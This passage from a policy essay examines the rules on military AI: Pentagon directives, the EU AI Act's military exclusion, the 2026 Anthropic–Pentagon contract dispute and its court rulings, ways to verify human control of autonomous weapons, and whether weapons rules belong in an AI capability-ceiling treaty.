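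The Pentagon judges its own compliance with the directive and can rewrite it. The government ordered an update in June 2026, two months after the Pentagon asked Congress for far more money for autonomous warfare. The officials who rewrite the directive therefore have reason to want more of the weapons it governs.

Presidential memoranda are also easy to replace. A framework that accompanied President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security forbade agencies to use AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump's administration issued a new national security memorandum in June 2026. Such documents bind the agencies that answer to the president, who can change them without a vote in Congress. They usually give nobody a right to sue. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 limits armed forces even less, because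 it is voluntary and does not deal with weapons, so a company could fully comply and still sell software that picks targets.

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law with heavy fines, but it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private contractor runs the system. Lawmakers excluded these uses because national security remains the responsibility of each member state and because they considered international law better suited to the conduct of war. The exclusion depends on purpose, so the same vision model can fall under the act when a company sells it to farmers and outside it when an army builds it into a drone. If the army lends its system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies to that use.

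### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies a model can limit by contract how the model is used. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, and the resulting dispute is the best evidence so far of how much such limits can achieve.

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has had a special version since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for work including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" instead, and on 9 January 2026 the defence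 secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

The change would have removed most of the protection the two prohibitions gave. No treaty or American statute bans autonomous weapons as such, so using one could be lawful as long as its attacks followed the laws of war. Surveillance law also does not stop American agencies from buying some data about people's movements from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI can combine many such pieces into a record of a person's life.

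Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two prohibitions. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models might remove the objection about weapons, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance. A capability ceiling could therefore help preserve the case against arming Claude if it halted progress before models became reliable enough.

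The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its software may support. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a memorandum in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model and its safeguards. Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

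Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened to declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy products out of government systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Using the Act would have meant treating the same product as essential. Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The United States attacked Iran on 28 February, using Maven with Claude built into it. In early March the Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

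Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair hearing beforehand. She also found that the designation broke the narrower of the two laws. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

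The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the broader law. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In April it had described Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as the impetus for the designation. The judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate" in the law, which covers the risk that somebody manipulates a product to deny its function. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read the word alongside others in the same list, such as "sabotage", and thought it required deliberate subversion.

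On the majority's reading, a supplier that trains its next model to refuse to steer weapons, and tells the Pentagon so in advance, could count as a security risk. Henderson's reading rules this out. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Thayer (2026) sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a military cannot plan properly if the vendor of a model it depends on reserves control over the model's lawful uses. That is a serious concern, since software should not stop halfway through a rescue. But it fits this case poorly, because Lin found that Anthropic had no access to the model once the Pentagon was running it. The concern applies more strongly to later versions, which Anthropic would train.

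Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also intervene. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill under discussion in July would stop the government from giving a domestic company this label for declining contract terms.

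The Pentagon has made agreements with eight other companies to use their AI on classified networks. OpenAI, one of the eight, published part of its terms, which bar the Pentagon from using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Department policy includes Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon could loosen this limit by rewriting its own directive.

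A supplier's rule therefore works only while the customer cannot easily get a model elsewhere. The Pentagon had nine willing or half-willing suppliers, so it lost only some time and one good model. An army that runs a downloaded model needs no supplier's consent. Such rules could become stronger if the leading companies all held to the same limits, but each company would gain by relaxing its limits while the others kept theirs.

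### Can anyone check that a person decided?

In most cases, the people who must follow these rules are also the ones who check compliance.

| Rule | Who is bound | What it forbids or requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | All states, though not all by the same treaties | No attacks on civilians and no excessive harm to them | Each state, and sometimes courts or UN investigators |
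| CCW talks | Nobody until 2028 at the earliest | Nothing specific to autonomous weapons | Nobody |
| REAIM declaration, 2026 | 35 countries, by a political promise | Human responsibility, testing and training | Each signatory |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States and China, by a political promise | No AI control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | The same | Humans involved in major military decisions | Neither side has explained |
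| Directive 3000.09 | US armed forces | Reviews for most autonomous weapons | Senior Pentagon officials |
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of civilian AI | Nothing for purely military AI | Nobody, for military uses |
| Anthropic's terms | Customers who accept them | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Nobody, since Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude |

Human control is much harder to inspect than chips or missiles. A country that builds 50 extra missiles needs months, a factory and somewhere to hide them. An army can turn off a drone's requirement for human approval in a second and turn it on again before inspectors arrive, without changing how the drone looks. Even an inspector with a copy of the drone's software would learn only what that copy does, since the army could load another version later.

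In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of every attack, containing the sensor data, the operator's commands and perhaps a video of the operator at work. To reveal any later tampering, the army would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It would send only this code to an international agency, which could not work out the file's contents from it. If somebody later accused the army of an unapproved attack, the army would have to hand over the file, and the agency would compute the code again. If the two codes matched, nobody had changed the record since the army computed the first one.

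The agency could also inspect records at random. American forces hit 5,500 targets in Iran in about 12 days. Suppose they had kept a record of each and forged 1% of them, or 55. An inspector who opened 100 records would have a 64% chance of finding at least one forgery, and opening 300 would raise the chance to 95%. This assumes that the inspector recognises a forgery on sight, which is doubtful now that AI can produce convincing video. A matching code shows only that the record is unchanged, so it cannot expose a file that was false from the start.

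Some attacks would leave no record. Investigators could compare the codes with wreckage, but in Ukraine they would have to sort through the remains of millions of drones and match each one to an army and a specific minute. Opening a record would also show a rival how good the sensors are and which intelligence led to the target. An army would resist that more strongly than having its chips counted.

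Physical evidence could support a narrower rule. The drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack had no antennas. Governments could ban drones that carry explosives and search for targets but have no radio receiver or cable, because nobody can approve their strikes after launch. This would be one of the few rules on autonomy that could be enforced by examining hardware, since inspectors could check drones at the factory and investigators could check wreckage. The rule would not cover a drone that has an antenna but doesn't use it, and it would need an exception for missiles that fly to fixed coordinates.

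A person can approve every target and still miss most of the mistakes. The officer in Gaza who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name would have left a perfect record of human control. Airport managers check whether screeners are paying attention by adding pictures of fake weapons to the X-ray images they see. An army could similarly put 40 deliberately wrong targets among the nominations its reviewers receive in an exercise. If the reviewers reject only ten, they catch about a quarter of mistakes, and the army can slow the pace or retrain them. A state could easily run such tests on its own forces and publish the results. A rival's inspectors could hardly do so, because they would need to insert false targets into the software that runs a war.

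Checks within a country can go further than checks between countries. Legislators can demand logs, courts can order officials to produce them, and soldiers can complain. But the Pentagon's report on the Minab strike was still unpublished eight months after the attack. Suppliers see even less, and Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's services only after newspapers had reported how the unit used them.

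### One agreement or two?

Supporters of a capability ceiling could put rules on use in the same agreement or leave them to separate talks. The MIRI draft mostly leaves them out, apart from some early promises in its appendix.

Combining a ceiling on AI capability with rules on military use would address the problem of substitutes, because the rules on use could limit what armies did with the chips and engineers that the ceiling freed. The two sets of rules could also share inspectors. If a general staff ran a permitted model in a declared data centre, the monitors already there could hold the codes for its targeting records. The combination might also attract more members. A ceiling needs many countries to control the sale of chips, and most of them have little hope of building superintelligence themselves. The 98 states that want binding rules on autonomous weapons would have a stronger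 reason to sign if the agreement also covered those weapons.

The argument for keeping weapons rules separate from the limit on training rests mainly on verification. If the agreement contained a promise that nobody could check, each side could always accuse the other of breaking it. A government that suspected its rival's drones of choosing their own targets might leave the whole agreement, ending the training limit too, which inspectors can check fairly well. Adding weapons would also add opponents. Russia and the United States have just weakened a far milder text in Geneva, whereas a ceiling on training could begin with only the United States and China. Generals who might tolerate a ceiling that spares their drones would oppose one that included them, and Ukraine could hardly give up guidance that helps it get through Russian jamming.

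Governments have separated hard questions from easier ones before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could not agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests, so they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They finished the negotiations in under two weeks. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but underground tests went on for decades.

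The history of chemical weapons shows the danger of banning only a weapon's use and of postponing a ban because it is hard to verify. A 1925 protocol forbade using chemical weapons in war but let states keep making them, and it had no inspections. When negotiators banned biological weapons in 1972, they left chemical weapons for later because these were harder to verify, and the treaty's members promised to keep negotiating. They took another 20 years to finish a chemical weapons ban with inspections. In the meantime, Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and killed thousands of people, in clear breach of the 1925 protocol.

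A ceiling agreement could include the few narrow rules on the use of AI that both main powers have already accepted, above all human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and commit its members to keep negotiating about the rest. Putting the nuclear promise in a treaty would not make it easier to verify, but a leader who wanted to drop it would have to break or renegotiate the treaty instead of ignoring an old summit statement. If the experts in Geneva produce a usable text by 2028, the members could adopt it without reopening the limits on training.
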